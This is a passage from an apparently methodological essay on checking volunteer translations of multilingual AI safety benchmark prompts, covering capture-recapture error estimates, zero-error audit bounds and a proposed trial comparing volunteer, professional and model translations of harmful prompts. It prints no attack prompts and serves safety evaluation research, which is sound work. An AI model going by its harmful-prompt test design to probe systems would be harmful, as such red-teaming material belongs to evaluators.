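Together they found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different errors, so about five of the estimated 30 remain unseen. A common correction for small numbers gives almost the same total: (21 × 16 ÷ 11) − 1 ≈ 29.5.

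*Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains that this method needs separate counts of the errors that only the first reviser found, only the second found and both found. Here the counts are 10, 5 and 10. The team can't calculate them if the second reviser works on a file that the first has already corrected. The two revisers also have to agree on what an error is.

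The most doubtful assumption is that all errors are equally easy to find and that the revisers miss them independently. In the earlier example of 20 easy slips and 10 hard, shared misreadings, each reviser finds 21 errors on average, and they have 18.45 in common. The formula gives a total of 21 × 21 ÷ 18.45 ≈ 23.9, which suggests that less than one error remains, but about 6.5 actually do. Revisers who learned the same English may therefore find mostly the same errors even when several remain.

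Revisers with different backgrounds would make this less likely, and more revisers would help. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) says suitable estimates need at least four inspectors. Many small-language teams won't have four revisers, so they should treat their estimate as a likely minimum.

The third method is a random audit of the finished translation. Suppose an outside speaker compares 60 randomly chosen items with the English and finds no errors. If the true error rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)⁶⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives:

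p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

The auditor can then say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 5%, which still allows for about 15 bad prompts in a set of 315. When a sample contains no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so showing a rate below 1% would take about 300 clean prompts, nearly the whole set.

The audit assumes that the auditor catches every wrong meaning in the sample, though the errors don't have to be equally easy to find. If the auditor catches only 70% of them, the limit rises to about 7%. The sample must also be random, because volunteers who choose their best 60 translations will get a good result.

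Real audits are often reported more confidently than their size allows. For *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), native speakers rated 50 machine-translated prompts per language, and none got the lowest score. If those prompts were a random sample, up to about 6% of a language's prompts could still deserve that score, and more could have smaller faults. In the 100-prompt check in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, agreement averaged about 97%. A language with three errors in 100 prompts could have a true error rate of nearly 8%.

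### A trial with volunteers, professionals and a model

These methods would show whether one team's translation was good enough to use. To test whether volunteer teams are generally reliable, researchers would need to have volunteers, professionals and a current language model translate the same prompts. A reasonable trial could use 300 harmful prompts and 100 harmless controls, none containing weapons or hacking secrets. It should include one language with many translators, such as Turkish, and at least two low-resource languages.

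The volunteers would work like a game translation team, with an entrance test, a glossary, group discussion and bilingual revision. The professionals would have the same glossary and background notes, and a second professional would revise their work. The model would receive the same material but no human help. No group could see another's translations, and the organisers would check the volunteers' and professionals' work for copied machine output.

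Both human groups should save their unrevised drafts. Researchers could then see whether the volunteers started out worse and whether revision closed the gap, which the Spanish game comparison couldn't show.

At least two outside bilingual reviewers per language would then compare every translation with the English, without knowing who or what had produced it. They would mark whether the request had changed in meaning, become milder or more explicit, or shifted in register. Each reviewer should see all three versions of a prompt, in random order and at different times, so that a strict reviewer is equally strict with every group. Chua and colleagues found that individual biases had a large effect in their two-person Malay and Tamil panels. Planting a few errors would show how much the reviewers missed.

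Next, the researchers would run each version several times on the same models. Speakers who didn't know which group had translated a prompt would compare a sample of the answers with the English request. They would mark each answer as harmful, refused or irrelevant. A judge model could label the rest, as long as the researchers reported how often it disagreed with the speakers in each language. Vij and colleagues found disagreement of 18.9% in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. They recommend blind testing and cross-checks between human annotators.

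Using the same prompts for every group makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the volunteers' and professionals' versions lead to different verdicts on 10% of the 300 harmful prompts, equally often in each direction. The 95% margin for the difference between their harmful-response rates is then:

1.96 × √(0.10 ÷ 300) ≈ 3.6 percentage points

With two separate sets of 300 prompts and a rate of about 20%, the margin of error would be 6.4 percentage points. The main result should still be the share of prompts whose meaning changed, because translation errors that raise the harmful-response rate can cancel out errors that lower it. The researchers should decide beforehand how large a difference they would accept. For a trial of this size, a realistic limit might be a mistranslation rate five percentage points above that of the professionals.

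Each group would need more than one team, because otherwise an unusually good volunteer could decide the result. Researchers could probably find three or four teams of each kind for Turkish. A smaller language might have only one, so its results would mainly show whether the method is possible there. The researchers should also record the hours each group worked, how many people left and which prompts they refused. If half the volunteers quit in distress, the method would be a bad one even if their translations were accurate.
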